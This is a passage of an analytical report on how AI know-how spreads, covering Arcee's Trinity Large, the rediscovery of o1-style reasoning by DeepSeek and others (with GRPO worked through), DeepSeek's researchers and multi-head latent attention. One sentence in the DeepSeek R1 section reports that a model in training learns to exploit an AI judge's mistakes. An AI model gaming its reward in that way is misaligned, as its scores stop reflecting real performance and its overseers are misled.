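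Still, the OPT-175B team and EleutherAI had more than published papers to draw on. Zhang had worked on scaling up reinforcement learning systems at OpenAI, as Fu notes, and EleutherAI's members spent a lot of time talking to researchers at DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. Collins's laser builders had also needed to talk to people who had a working laser. But neither AI team seems to have included anyone who had trained GPT-3, so fairly indirect contact may have been enough.

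The logbook then put some of this tacit knowledge in writing. Meta AI's *Democratizing access to large-scale language models with OPT-175B* presents the release as part of responsible publication. Other teams now cite the logbook, and the course notes use it to teach testing, monitoring and recovery from failures. Parts of this knowledge reached the classroom much sooner than the biotech stars' techniques did.

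### Arcee's Trinity Large

By 2025, a team could start from much more public knowledge. Arcee AI, a San Francisco company with about 30 employees, is the best-documented example of what a small team could do with it.

Arcee had few if any frontier researchers. Its business was adapting other companies' open-weight models, such as Llama, Mistral and Qwen, for corporate customers, according to Tom's Hardware Italia's *C'è vita per l'IA open-source. Lo dice Arcee AI*. Its technology chief, Lucas Atkins, once worked on voice assistants for cars. Arcee released its first model trained from scratch, with 4.5 billion parameters, in July 2025. In January 2026 it released Trinity Large, which has 400 billion parameters.

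Trinity Large is a mixture-of-experts model, so it contains many specialised sub-networks and uses only a few of them for each token. About 13 billion of its parameters are active at a time. Arcee trained it on 17 trillion tokens, according to the *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026). The usual rule of thumb of six operations per active parameter per token gives about 1.3 × 10²⁴ operations, which is roughly four times the compute used for GPT-3, a sixteenth of that for GPT-4 and perhaps a fiftieth of that for GPT-5.

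News reports often give $20 million as the cost of the training run. According to a company statement quoted in Interconnects' *Arcee AI goes all in on open models*, that sum covered compute, salaries, data, storage and operations for four models over six months. The spending still put the company's survival at risk, since Arcee had raised just under $50 million in total, according to VentureBeat's *Arcee's U.S.-made, open source Trinity Large and 10T-checkpoint offer rare look*.

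Atkins told Interconnects that the team spent about two months reading papers and picking techniques that another lab had already used, that came from a reputable team, or that had convincing tests behind them. One was Muon, the optimiser from the nanoGPT speedrun. Moonshot had just used it to train Kimi K2, which Atkins took as proof that it could produce a good large model. Nobody had published a comparison with the standard optimiser at that size, and there was no widely available code for running Muon on so many chips.

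The interviewer, Nathan Lambert, also works on the Olmo models at Ai2, a non-profit research institute. Lambert said a place like Ai2 would have wanted serious evidence of its own before adopting Muon. Arcee relied on Moonshot's result instead, which saved the time and compute needed to gather that evidence. But it turned down two other known techniques because it was already trying so many new things that the cause of any failure would have been hard to find.

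Arcee first trained a version with 26 billion parameters on 512 chips for about 45 days, mainly to learn what could go wrong, and then trained the full model on 2,048 newer chips for 33 days. It also bought some of the expertise from other companies. DatologyAI, a start-up that specialises in training data, worked almost as part of Arcee's research team, and staff at another start-up, Prime Intellect, co-wrote the technical report.

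Published methods still failed at one important task, balancing the load across sub-networks. In early runs, some of the 256 sub-networks stopped receiving tokens and the model stopped improving, according to The Decoder's *Arcee AI spent half its venture capital*. The standard method made the same size of correction whether a sub-network was slightly or hugely overloaded, so the system swung back and forth. Arcee invented a method that makes corrections in proportion to the imbalance and smooths them over time. It was in a hurry and introduced five other fixes at the same time, so nobody can say how much each one contributed. The run then finished without any sudden jumps in the error.

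### How far behind Trinity was

When Arcee planned Trinity Large in mid-2025, it aimed to match the base version of Z.ai's GLM-4.5, and it roughly did. By the time Trinity Large came out, GLM-4.5 was six months old and Z.ai had released two successors built on the same base.

Arcee also said Trinity Large was comparable to Meta's largest Llama 4 model. Forbes Croatia's *Najbolji otvoreni AI modeli dolaze iz Kine. Ovaj startup želi to promijeniti* reports an investment firm's estimate that Llama 4 cost more than $300 million to train. If both claims are right, Arcee matched a nine-month-old model for about a fifteenth of the cost. But Llama 4 was well behind the frontier when it came out, so the comparison is better evidence of Meta's troubles than of Arcee's strength.

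A reasoning version followed in April 2026, and Arcee compared it with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. On PinchBench, a test of agent tasks, it scored 91.9 and Opus scored 93.3. On GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions, it scored 76.3 against 89.2, so it got more than twice as many questions wrong. Small teams seem to match a specialised skill more easily than general ability, though Arcee reported these scores itself and had tuned the model for agent tasks.

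The result was good enough for investors to value Arcee at more than $1 billion in September 2026 (Dina, 2026, *Arcee AI raises Series B at a $1bn+ valuation*). Reflection AI, founded by two former Google DeepMind researchers, is much closer to the talent view's idea of a promising company. It had raised over $2 billion to build American open-weight models, but in August 2026 it still had not released its first one, according to Mint's *The race to build an American alternative to cheap AI from China*. Its model may turn out far better than Trinity, but so far Arcee has done more without star researchers and with a hundredth of the money. Neither company had overtaken the Chinese developers, whose open-weight models still performed better than American ones.

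### Public institutes

Publicly funded teams have reproduced much of the same know-how at a smaller scale. BigScience trained BLOOM in 2022 on 384 chips, using compute worth about €3 million from French research agencies and help from engineers at the AI company Hugging Face. Spain's Barcelona Supercomputing Center then trained Salamandra, a family of models with up to 40 billion parameters. The *Salamandra Technical Report* (2025) describes a mostly uneventful process. The team used Nvidia's standard training software and fixed bugs in it during preliminary tests. After that, they mainly had to restart the run after hardware faults on a cluster so new that it was not yet in regular service.

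The Spanish team evidently knew how to train the model, but the computing was slow. Training took 49 days for the model with seven billion parameters, and the team expected the largest one to take about 215 days, more than six times as long as Trinity Large took. Competing models improve a lot in seven months.

LLM360, an open research project, trained a 65-billion-parameter model called K2 (unrelated to Moonshot's K2) on 480 chips and published its procedure in unusual detail. *LLM360 K2* (2025) explains that one failed chip stops the whole job, and that hardware failed almost every week. The team kept four spare machines beside the 60 in use, swapped one in after each failure, and restarted from the latest of its 360 saved copies of the model. Meta's engineers had improvised a similar but less orderly procedure in 2021.

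### What is common knowledge now

The table compares GPT-3 with its replica and with Trinity Large.

| | GPT-3 | OPT-175B | Trinity Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published | May 2020 | May 2022 | January 2026 |
| Team | 25 core members | 11 core members | About 30 in the whole company |
| Final training run | About $12 million | About $1.7 million | No separate figure |
| Whole project | About $49 million, compute only | About $6 million, compute only | $20 million, including salaries, data and three smaller models |
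| Main parts reused | Earlier OpenAI designs | GPT-3's published settings, Nvidia's training code | Muon, mixture-of-experts designs from papers, DatologyAI's data work |
| Standing at release | The leader | Close to GPT-3, behind Gopher and PaLM | Close to GLM-4.5's base model, then six months old |

The most obvious change is that keeping a mid-sized training run going has become routine. *Efficient Training of Large Language Models on Distributed Infrastructures*, a 2024 survey, reports that Meta's run had more than 40 interruptions in one two-week period, or about three a day for every thousand chips. When Meta trained Llama 3 on 16,384 chips, it had 466 interruptions in 54 days, or about one every two days for every thousand chips. The two counts may not include the same kinds of failure, but that alone is unlikely to explain a fivefold difference.

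But a cluster that size still stopped nearly nine times a day. Arcee used an eighth as many chips and the institutes used far fewer, so they got no practice at that scale from these runs.

Model design has also become largely public, though different companies now publish it. In 2020 and 2021, followers learned from OpenAI, Google, DeepMind and Nvidia. Cottier predicted in 2022, with 70% confidence, that the top three developers would publish less about their language models, and leading labs now keep most of their methods private. Arcee learned largely from Moonshot and Z.ai. Z.ai, then called Zhipu, was a follower in 2022, when it helped Tsinghua University build a model that Cottier thought was probably better than GPT-3. The diffusion cascade continued after the leaders became more secretive because companies a few months behind them had reasons to publish.

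Good data is much less widely available. Cottier did not count data as a serious obstacle in 2022, but was judging the cost of collecting raw text. Zhang and colleagues already suspected that PaLM beat other models mainly because its data was better and more varied. Arcee made more than eight trillion tokens of synthetic text. Even with a specialist partner, it needed many attempts to find a data mixture that worked at full size, because results from small tests didn't always hold. It published the model's parameters but kept the data private, as the Chinese developers do.

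Copying also involves a delay. Arcee chose GLM-4.5 as its target in mid-2025 and took six months to reach it, so it finished at least six months behind a model that was not the best in the world even when it was new. A follower can shorten this delay by building faster, but can't remove it while it is still copying.

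## Reasoning models: how fast an unpublished method was rediscovered

The teams that copied GPT-3 could read its size, design and training settings in a paper. When OpenAI announced o1, the first reasoning model, on 12 September 2024, it published much less detail. Before answering, o1 writes a long chain of thought in which it tries approaches, checks steps and corrects mistakes. According to OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), o1 solved 74% of the problems on AIME, a competition for the strongest American high-school mathematicians, while the company's earlier model GPT-4o solved about a tenth.

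OpenAI disclosed that it had trained o1 with large-scale reinforcement learning on chains of thought, and that the model's results improved steadily with more of this training and more time per question. It did not disclose the algorithm, the training data, the model's size or the compute. It hid the raw chains of thought from users, citing competitive advantage as one reason.

### The first comparable models

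OpenAI published o1's scores in September but released only a weaker early version, o1-preview. Customers got the full model in December. The table measures each rival's lag from the September announcement.

| Model | Developer | Release | Lag | Type of model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| k0-math | Moonshot | November 2024 | 2 months | Mathematics only |
| R1-Lite-Preview | DeepSeek | 20 November 2024 | 2.3 months | Early version |
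| QwQ-32B-Preview | Alibaba | 28 November 2024 | 2.5 months | Early version, open-weight |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | Google | 19 December 2024 | 3.2 months | Experimental |
| R1 | DeepSeek | 20 January 2025 | 4.3 months | Close to the full o1, open-weight |
| k1.5 | Moonshot | 20 January 2025 | 4.3 months | Close to the full o1, by Moonshot's tests |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Anthropic | 24 February 2025 | 5.4 months | Full product |

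Two Chinese companies matched the full o1 on the same day, a little over four months after OpenAI announced it and about six weeks after customers could use it. Chinese companies usually lag by about seven months. Longport, a site for investors, reported that Moonshot had released an upgrade every month from November to January.

A release date shows when a company had a product ready, which may be long after it understood the method. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) repeats a word-of-mouth claim that Anthropic reimplemented reasoning about two weeks after the o1 announcement. The claim is plausible and, if true, would mean that Anthropic spent most of its five-month lag on other things. OpenAI had probably also finished o1 some time before announcing it, which would make the true lags longer.

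### How DeepSeek trained R1

DeepSeek described its method in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). The company started from its own base model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, which had only been pretrained, and collected questions whose answers a computer can check: 26,000 in mathematics, 22,000 multiple-choice science questions, 15,000 logic puzzles and 17,000 programming problems with tests. The model received a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, plus a little more for putting its reasoning in a marked section before the answer. DeepSeek left out mathematical proofs because they are hard to check automatically.

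DeepSeek did not score the reasoning itself. It also avoided using a second AI model as a judge at this stage, because a model in training learns to exploit a judge's mistakes.

The training algorithm was Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). For each question the model writes 16 answers, and the algorithm compares each answer with the other 15:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean) ÷ standard deviation

Here rᵢ is the reward for answer i, and the mean and standard deviation are those of the 16 rewards. If four answers are right and 12 are wrong, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each right answer gets +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. Training then makes the right answers more likely and the wrong ones less likely. If all 16 are wrong, every Aᵢ is zero and the question has no effect on training. The method therefore needs a base model that gets some hard questions right by chance.

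Two brakes keep the process stable. The full quantity that training maximises is the average over the 16 answers of

min(ρᵢAᵢ, clip(ρᵢ)Aᵢ) − βD

where ρᵢ is how likely the model now is to write answer i, divided by how likely it was when it wrote it. The clip stops rewarding a change once ρᵢ passes a limit, and DeepSeek set a loose one, at 11. D measures how far the model has drifted from an older copy of itself, which DeepSeek replaced every 400 steps, and β sets the size of that penalty.

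The standard algorithm, PPO, trains a second model of about the same size to predict the reward. GRPO uses the group's average reward instead, which saves memory and compute. In DeepSeek's own comparison, PPO did nearly as well after careful tuning, so GRPO's main advantage was convenience.

DeepSeek first used this method alone, without showing the model any human examples of reasoning, and called the result R1-Zero. Over 10,400 steps of 512 answers each, or about 5.3 million answers, the model's AIME score rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its answers grew longer, and after about step 8,000 it began to write "wait" much more often and then reconsider its work. DeepSeek had not taught it to do this. The run took 198 hours on 512 chips.

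R1-Zero was hard to use. It mixed Chinese and English and followed instructions poorly. To make R1, DeepSeek went back to the base model and added four stages:

1. It trained the model on a few thousand readable examples, which people and an AI model had rewritten from R1-Zero's own correct answers.
2. It repeated the reinforcement learning, with an extra reward for staying in one language.
3. It had the resulting model answer many more questions, kept the correct and readable answers, added 200,000 examples of ordinary tasks such as writing, and trained the base model on all 800,000.
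4. It ran a shorter round of reinforcement learning, and in the last 400 steps it added AI judges of helpfulness and harmlessness.

These stages did little for the model's reasoning. The AIME score fell to 59.0% after the first, recovered to 74.0% after the second and ended at 79.8%, barely above R1-Zero's. But R1 scored 83.3 on a test of following instructions, compared with 46.6 for R1-Zero.

### R1 beside o1

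The table compares DeepSeek's results for its two models with those OpenAI reported for the December version of o1. All are percentages except the Codeforces rating, which works like a chess rating.

| Test | o1 | R1-Zero | R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | 79.2 | 77.9 | 79.8 |
| MATH-500 (mathematics) | 96.4 | 95.9 | 97.3 |
| GPQA Diamond (hard science) | 75.7 | 75.8 | 71.5 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 63.4 | 50.0 | 65.9 |
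| Codeforces (programming contests) | 2,061 | 1,444 | 2,029 |
| Aider (editing code) | 61.7 | 12.2 | 53.3 |
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 47.0 | 30.3 | 30.1 |

R1 beat o1 on five of the 11 measures for which DeepSeek had results from both models, and *DeepSeek Sharpens Its Reasoning* gives the same count. DeepSeek ran R1's tests itself and acknowledges that R1's training data may have included paraphrases of older test questions. Chatbot Arena, which is independent of DeepSeek, ranks models by having people vote between anonymous answers. In late January 2025, R1 tied for first place there with o1 and a Google model after the ranking was adjusted for style.

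The biggest gap between DeepSeek's and OpenAI's models is on SimpleQA, which tests recall of facts. Models learn facts mostly in pretraining, so DeepSeek seems to have matched OpenAI's reasoning method without matching its base model.

That would fit Epoch AI's compute estimates. Epoch puts R1's total at about 4 × 10²⁴ operations and o1's at 4 × 10²⁵, and calls the o1 figure a speculative guesstimate. That figure assumes that OpenAI built o1 on GPT-4o and that the reasoning training added little compute, so the tenfold gap is nearly all a difference between the base models. It is therefore weak evidence of how efficiently the two companies did the reasoning training.

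Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale* estimated that the reasoning training that turned DeepSeek's base model into R1 took 6 × 10²³ operations and cost about $1 million. DeepSeek later reported 147,000 chip-hours, or $294,000 at rental prices, so Epoch's estimate was probably too high. DeepSeek had also spent roughly $6 million on the base model. Neither DeepSeek figure includes failed experiments or salaries.

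### What the followers had to go on

OpenAI's rivals had help from proof that the method worked, hints about how it worked, and research that was already public before September 2024.

Proof that an idea works changes which projects are worth paying for. Suppose a lab thinks an idea would be worth $100 million, would cost $20 million to try and has a 10% chance of working. The expected gain is $10 million, half the cost, so the lab should not try it. If a rival then shows that the idea works, and the lab raises its own chances to 80%, the expected gain is $80 million and it should start at once. If its first attempts fail, the lab also knows that the fault lies in the attempts and not in the idea. Epoch AI calls this the "four minute mile" effect.

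Its other example is AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins. After DeepMind showed its results and a rough outline of the design, a small academic team built its own version, RoseTTAFold, within seven months, before DeepMind had published the details. RoseTTAFold scored 80.3 on a measure of accuracy, compared with 90.2 for AlphaFold 2. The team got most of the result from knowing that the method worked and roughly how, and the remaining gap came from the missing details or from DeepMind's greater skill and compute.

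OpenAI revealed a fair amount about how o1 worked. It named the technique, showed that results improved with compute, and published several complete chains of thought as examples. Its researchers then discussed o1 in public, including in a talk that OpenAI posted in October. Experts recognised the approach almost immediately. In van Doorn's *OpenAI "Learning to Reason with LLMs"* (2024), a thread on a forum for computer-checked mathematics, Jason Rute commented seven minutes after the first post that the approach was very reminiscent of methods that already worked for proving theorems.

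But some of the public material favored a method that other labs turned out not to need. In May 2023 OpenAI had published a method that trained a second model to check each step of a solution, which worked better than checking only the whole solution at the end. Understanding AI's *The real research behind the wild rumors about OpenAI's Q\* project* notes that step-by-step checking is harder to automate. DeepSeek did without it. So did Moonshot, according to the blogger morluto, who writes that the company deliberately avoided the more complicated techniques and put its effort into better data. The two labs thus arrived separately at a simpler method than the one OpenAI had published. OpenAI hasn't said exactly how it trained o1, though its research chief, Mark Chen, acknowledged after R1's release that DeepSeek had independently found some of the core ideas.

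Earlier research supplied most of the methods. Researchers had published PPO in 2017 and step-by-step prompting in 2022. DeepSeek had published GRPO in *DeepSeekMath* (2024), seven months before o1, and had used it to improve a small model that then beat much larger open models at mathematics. Like DeepMind when GPT-3 appeared, DeepSeek was already working in this direction and mainly lacked a reason to hurry.

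Of the three, proof that it could be done probably influenced the timing most. GRPO was public from February 2024, but no other company released a comparable reasoning model before OpenAI's announcement in September. Five did in the next five and a half months. The effect of the proof can't be cleanly separated from that of the hints, because the announcement contained both. Better base models could also explain the timing. GRPO can't improve a model that never answers correctly, and several labs' models may have become good enough in 2024 regardless of OpenAI.

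It is disputed whether DeepSeek also distilled OpenAI's models, which would be a fourth kind of help. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, said there was "substantial evidence" that it had, but did not describe the evidence, according to Fortune (2025). DeepSeek told the scientists who reviewed its paper for Nature that R1 had not copied OpenAI's reasoning examples, though its base model had absorbed some OpenAI answers from the web. One reviewer, Lewis Tunstall of Hugging Face, could not rule out copying but thought other labs' replications showed that DeepSeek did not need to copy, according to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*.

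### Cheap reproductions

DeepSeek released R1's parameters and described its method but kept the training data private. Interconnects' *DeepSeek R1's recipe to replicate o1 and the future of reasoning LMs* explained the stages of that method for others. Within weeks, Tunstall's team at Hugging Face and a project called Open Thoughts were publicly trying to rebuild the missing parts, according to Fortune (2025).

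Others reported successes for very little money. In January 2025 Jiayi Pan, a doctoral student at Berkeley, used reinforcement learning to train a model with three billion parameters on a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. The model learned to try combinations and check them, as R1-Zero had, and the work cost less than $30. A team led from Stanford instead made a model called s1 by training an existing model with 32 billion parameters on 1,000 questions, each with a chain of thought from Google's Gemini. The run took 26 minutes on 16 chips and cost under $50. s1 scored 57% on AIME, compared with 45% for o1-preview.

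Pan's experiment reproduced the central finding, that rewarding correct answers is enough to bring out checking and searching, but only on one puzzle, and the model gained no general ability. s1 reproduced the behaviour by imitating a model that already reasoned, so it did not rediscover the method, and it scored well below o1-preview on hard science questions. Both teams also began from open-weight models that Alibaba had pretrained at far greater expense. The $30 and $50 therefore cover only the last step, and the teams got the earlier ones for free.

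DeepSeek trained several of Alibaba's small models on R1's answers, and the results depended heavily on the starting model. The 32-billion-parameter model reached 72.6% on AIME, while the 1.5-billion-parameter model reached 28.9%, according to figures Epoch AI collected.

### What secrecy bought

OpenAI had worked on this problem for years. It had been publishing on models that check mathematical solutions since 2021, and its step-by-step paper came out 16 months before o1. In November 2023, ten months before o1, rumours spread about an OpenAI project called Q*, which news reports later linked to o1. OpenAI's four-month lead looks short next to ten to 16 months of development, so secrecy seems to have gained it little.

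The comparison is unfair to OpenAI, though, because it counts DeepSeek's time only from September 2024. DeepSeek took 11 months to get from GRPO to R1, about as long as OpenAI took from the Q* rumours to o1. The two companies may have worked on the problem for similar periods, with OpenAI a few months ahead and exploring the dead ends.

It also isn't clear that OpenAI would have lost much by publishing everything. R1 needed a strong base model, DeepSeek-V3, which DeepSeek released only in late December 2024. The reinforcement learning for R1-Zero and R1 then took less than 12 days. Knowing OpenAI's full method in September would have saved DeepSeek experiments, but it could hardly have released a model as good as R1 before its base model was ready. Hiding the details may therefore have gained OpenAI only weeks against DeepSeek. OpenAI gained more by saying nothing, while rivals had only rumours,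 until o1 was finished.

Other labs rediscovered the method quickly partly because reasoning training builds on an existing model. Epoch AI points out that even a lab that instantly understood a rival's innovation would need perhaps three months for a new training run. Starting from an existing model nearly eliminates this delay. A pretraining secret should last longer, because a follower has to train a new model from scratch.

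### Leading labs publish less

Most frontier developers have disclosed little about how they train reasoning models, and Epoch AI names DeepSeek as the main exception. Google DeepMind, long known for open research, has also become more guarded. In April 2025 the Financial Times cited seven current and former DeepMind scientists in reporting that the company had introduced stricter vetting of papers, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind's new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). DeepMind now holds back "strategic" papers on generative AI for six months, and Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025) quotes a researcher who could not imagine the company publishing the transformer papers today.

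A six-month publication embargo lasts longer than DeepSeek and Moonshot took to match o1. If a rival's product reveals the main idea, as o1 did, the embargo covers most of the period in which a paper would have helped others. It also keeps followers from learning about ideas that never reach a product, which may matter more because followers wouldn't know to look for them.

Secrecy may drive some researchers away from a lab. DeepMind's balance of hires and departures worsened as it tightened its publication rules, according to Zeki, a firm that tracks AI researchers (Fortune, 2026). Zeki's researchers think the rules may have made DeepMind less appealing to people who want to publish. But 25% of those who left in the past year went to Anthropic and 14% to OpenAI, which are hardly more open, so pay and prospects are likelier reasons for leaving.

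Leaders' secrecy matters less as long as followers publish their methods. DeepSeek published a working method for reasoning models with R1 in January 2025. Huan Sun, an AI researcher at Ohio State University, told Nature that almost all work that year on reinforcement learning in language models might have been inspired by R1.

### What the rediscovery means for each side

This is about the best evidence there is for the catch-up view. The advance was one of the largest since GPT-3, its inventors kept the method private, and several companies had a version of it within three months. A company that hired a researcher from OpenAI in October 2024 to learn o1's method would have gained knowledge that was no longer secret by January.

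Proponents of the talent view can reply that somebody still had to go first. Sequoia Capital's *Noam Brown, Ilge Akkaya & Hunter Lightman of OpenAI's o1 Research Team* calls the combination of language models with this kind of reinforcement learning a "holy grail" for many leading labs. Much of the technical knowledge they needed was public, and R1-Zero's training run cost about $200,000 at rental prices, so dozens of companies could have paid for one like it. They lacked either a good enough base model or the conviction to keep spending on experiments that might lead nowhere, and that conviction is research taste, or something close to it.

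Compute complicates that reply. Epoch AI notes that reasoning models, like the transformer, came from a company with far more compute than most, and such a company can try several uncertain ideas at once. It can also pull ahead again after others have caught up. OpenAI trained o3 with ten times as much reasoning compute as o1 and released it four months after the full o1, according to The Decoder's *Compute scaling drives reasoning model gains but cannot last forever*. By then researchers knew that more of this training gave better results, so o3 needed less insight than o1 had, but many more chips.

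## DeepSeek: who built its models

DeepSeek matched o1 about four months after OpenAI announced it, when few people outside China could have named anyone who worked there. The company is therefore the main test of whether researchers trained in China can do frontier work. Liang Wenfeng founded it in 2023 with money from High-Flyer, a Chinese hedge fund he also founded, which trades using computer models. High-Flyer already owned about 10,000 advanced Nvidia chips, so Liang's recruits had computing power that most young Chinese researchers lacked.

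### Whom Liang hired

Liang explained his hiring in two long interviews with a Chinese business outlet. In the first, *The Madness of High-Flyer*, 于 (2023) asked whether he would recruit from labs such as OpenAI's. Liang said experienced people were the right choice for short-term goals, but basic ability, creativity and enthusiasm mattered more in the long run. China had plenty of candidates by that standard, he said. Recent graduates held most of the core technical posts at High-Flyer. Liang thought experience could even get in the way, because an experienced person says at once how to do something, while an inexperienced one keeps trying until they find what fits the situation.

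By the second interview, in July 2024, DeepSeek's V2 model had drawn attention abroad, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, had suggested that the company employed wizards. "There are no wizards," Liang replied, according to the translation in ChinaTalk's *Deepseek*. He described the team as mostly new graduates of top universities, fourth- or fifth-year doctoral students, and people who had graduated a few years earlier. He said nobody on the V2 team had returned from overseas. The world's top 50 experts might not be in China, he said, "but perhaps we can train such talents ourselves".

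DeepSeek's founder, Liang, did not think copying was enough. In 2023 he said that a company could replicate a model cheaply, in a few attempts, from public papers and code, whereas research took many more experiments and better people. In 2024 he said that the real gap between China and the United States was between imitation and originality, and that China would always be a follower if this did not change. Many people cite DeepSeek as evidence that others can catch up using published knowledge, but Liang was trying to do original research, which is harder than catching up.

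He also gave unproven people unusual freedom. Anyone could use the company's chips without approval, and people mostly chose their own work until an idea looked promising enough for Liang to commit more resources. The company seems to have kept this up as it grew. *Despite China’s 996 culture, DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng says his workers don’t* (Royle, 2026) reports that Liang told a 2026 meeting that assigned tasks should take up no more than half of an employee's time.

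That remark comes from a leaked transcript. Momentum Works, a research firm that translated part of it, says Liang has not confirmed the recording. Fan and Li (2026), in *DeepSeek said to tell backers of funding pause after viral posts*, call the comments "widely attributed" to him and report that DeepSeek suspended a funding round days after they spread.

### Counting the authors

Two studies from Stanford University's Hoover Institution tried to establish where DeepSeek's people came from. For *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent and Implications for US Innovation*, Zegart and Johnston (2025) looked up everyone named on the company's first five main papers in OpenAlex, a free research catalogue that lists each author's publications, citations and affiliations. They arranged the affiliations by year to reconstruct each career. Their update, published in June 2026, added two more papers.

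| | April 2025 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers | 5 | 7 |
| Authors | 223 | 356 |
| Authors with known affiliations | 201 | 271 |
| Only ever at Chinese institutions | 111 (55.2%) | 145 (53.5%) |
| Ever at a US institution | 49 | 80 |
| Core team (on every paper) only ever at Chinese institutions | 14 of 28 | 10 of 31 |
| Median citations, all authors | 249 | 681 |
| Average citations, authors with a US affiliation | About 2,200 | 4,108 |

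More than half of the authors with known affiliations had never worked or studied outside China, as far as the catalogue shows. In the first study, 31 of the 49 people with an American affiliation had spent just one year in the United States. This group was also the most cited. Stanford HAI's *Policy Implications of DeepSeek AI’s Talent Base* (2025) presents the same findings to policymakers using the same data, so it does not confirm them independently.

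Not all of DeepSeek's authors are researchers. The company credited 197 people on its V3 paper, and nearly a quarter of them worked only on labelling data or on business and compliance. The 2026 study used a stricter rule for inclusion, which may have removed some people like these.

The 53.5% also excludes 85 authors with no known affiliation. The share would be 65% if all of them had worked only in China and 41% if none had. The true figure is probably in the upper part of that range, since the ten people the first study excluded for the same reason had published very little and were presumably young.

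### Where the records go wrong

The bigger problem is that many Chinese researchers share a name, and a catalogue can easily merge their records. The 2025 study shows Liang moving repeatedly between China and the United States, although the 2024 interview describes his background as entirely local. The study also links other DeepSeek authors to a drug company, a children's hospital and a fuel-cell manufacturer. Some of those links may be real, but many probably belong to other people with the same names.

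A profile that merges two people lists more papers, citations and countries than either person's own profile would, so the study probably overstates how many authors have been to the United States. Merging alone could also make the group with US affiliations look more accomplished. That group may still be the strongest, but the citation averages are poor evidence for it.

The core team's figures suggest how noisy the data are. Nobody can join a group defined by appearing on every paper, so the 31 people in the 2026 core should be the same 31 as in 2025. Yet 14 of them had China-only careers in the first study and ten in the second. Four people may have gone abroad within 14 months, but changes in the catalogue are at least as likely an explanation.

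The records can also omit foreign experience. Someone who took a master's degree abroad and published nothing there would appear to have trained only in China. A Chinese address does not rule out an American employer, since Microsoft has long run research labs in China.

Liang's claim that the V2 team had no returnees conflicts with the catalogue, which lists US affiliations for eight members of the core team. Name errors explain some of the conflict. The rest may come from different definitions, because a student who spent a year at an American university during a Chinese doctorate could count as local to Liang but internationally mobile to Zegart and Johnston. By either account, Chinese universities did most of the training. In the first study, 53 authors had connections with the Chinese Academy of Sciences or its institutes, and Peking University and Tsinghua University had the next most.

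### Were they already established?

Zegart and Johnston argue that DeepSeek's researchers were more experienced than the press assumed. The median member of the core team had 501 citations, compared with a median of 338 for the 265 people OpenAI credited on its o1 safety report. They conclude that many of DeepSeek's central people were arguably more established academically.

The comparison is uneven because it sets DeepSeek's core authors against OpenAI's whole list. The median for all of DeepSeek's authors was 249, lower than OpenAI's. OpenAI's average was far higher, at 4,403 against 1,059, because a few of its authors are extremely well known. This is what one would expect if OpenAI hires stars and DeepSeek doesn't.

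Zegart and Johnston also collected the citations late, in February 2025, after other researchers had had a year to cite DeepSeek's early papers. Some of the core team's citations therefore came from the work that the team's reputation was supposed to explain. The 2026 update reports that the core team's median rose from roughly 700 citations to 1,200 in a year, and attributes this partly to how quickly the field took up DeepSeek's 2025 work. The first study, however, had reported a median of 501. A better test would count only the citations each person had before joining DeepSeek, which neither study reports.

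### Where leading Chinese researchers work

The Hoover studies emphasise that most of DeepSeek's US-trained authors went back to China, and treat this as a failure by the United States to keep talent. But the studies look only at people who wrote papers for a Chinese company, and almost anyone in that sample who had been to America would have had to return to be included. The sample therefore can't show how often Chinese researchers who train in the United States go home.

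A study from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace avoids this problem by following researchers from 2019 onward. *In the AI race, Chinese talent still drives American research* (Metz and Tan, 2025) reports that of 100 leading Chinese AI researchers who were at American universities or companies in 2019, the study found 87 still doing research at US institutions. An earlier study by the Paulson Institute had estimated that Chinese researchers made up nearly a third of the world's top AI talent, and that most of them worked for American institutions.

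So the best-known Chinese researchers who went to America have mostly stayed. But the Carnegie figure covers people who were already established in 2019, and younger researchers may be choosing differently. Many told Metz and Tan that visas had become harder to get and that they were afraid to leave the country in case they could not return.

American AI labs, like Chinese ones, get some of their researchers from Chinese schools and universities. The 11 new researchers Meta named when it announced its superintelligence lab were all immigrants educated in other countries, and seven were born in China. DeepSeek is evidence that people educated in China can also do important work without leaving.

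### Multi-head latent attention

DeepSeek's own designs include multi-head latent attention, which came out with V2 in May 2024 and reduces the memory a model needs while generating text.

A language model writes one token at a time, and for each one it draws information from all the earlier tokens through many parallel units called heads. For each earlier token, a head computes a key, which is a list of numbers to match against, and a value, which is the information to pass on if the match is good. The head then forms a query q for the current position and scores each earlier token by multiplying q by that token's key k. Recomputing all the keys and values for every new token would be wasteful, so the model stores them. In long conversations, this store takes up a lot of a chip's memory and limits how many users the chip can serve.

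V2 has 128 heads, with 128 numbers in each key and 128 in each value. Stored in the usual way, that is 128 × 256 = 32,768 numbers per token in every layer of the model. Other developers had already saved memory by making heads share keys and values, which tends to cost some accuracy. DeepSeek instead stores one compressed list, c, of 512 numbers for each token, and every head works out its own key from it:

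k = Uc

Here U is a table of numbers that the head learns in training. Values work the same way with a different table.

Unpacking every old key at each step would take a lot of computing, but algebra offers a shortcut:

q · (Uc) = (Uᵀq) · c

The model can transform the query once and compare it directly with the compressed lists, so it never has to rebuild the old keys.

This doesn't work once the model also has to record word order. Modern models record a token's position by rotating its key by an angle that depends on that position. The rotation comes between q and U and differs for every token, so no single transformed query works for all of them. DeepSeek left the compressed part unrotated and put the position in a separate key of 64 numbers, which all the heads share. The model then stores 512 + 64 = 576 numbers per token in each layer, less than 2% of 32,768.

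Published savings are smaller, probably because the comparison models already shared keys. According to ChinaTalk's translation, memory use is 5–13% of the usual design's, and DeepSeek reported using 93.3% less memory than its previous large model.

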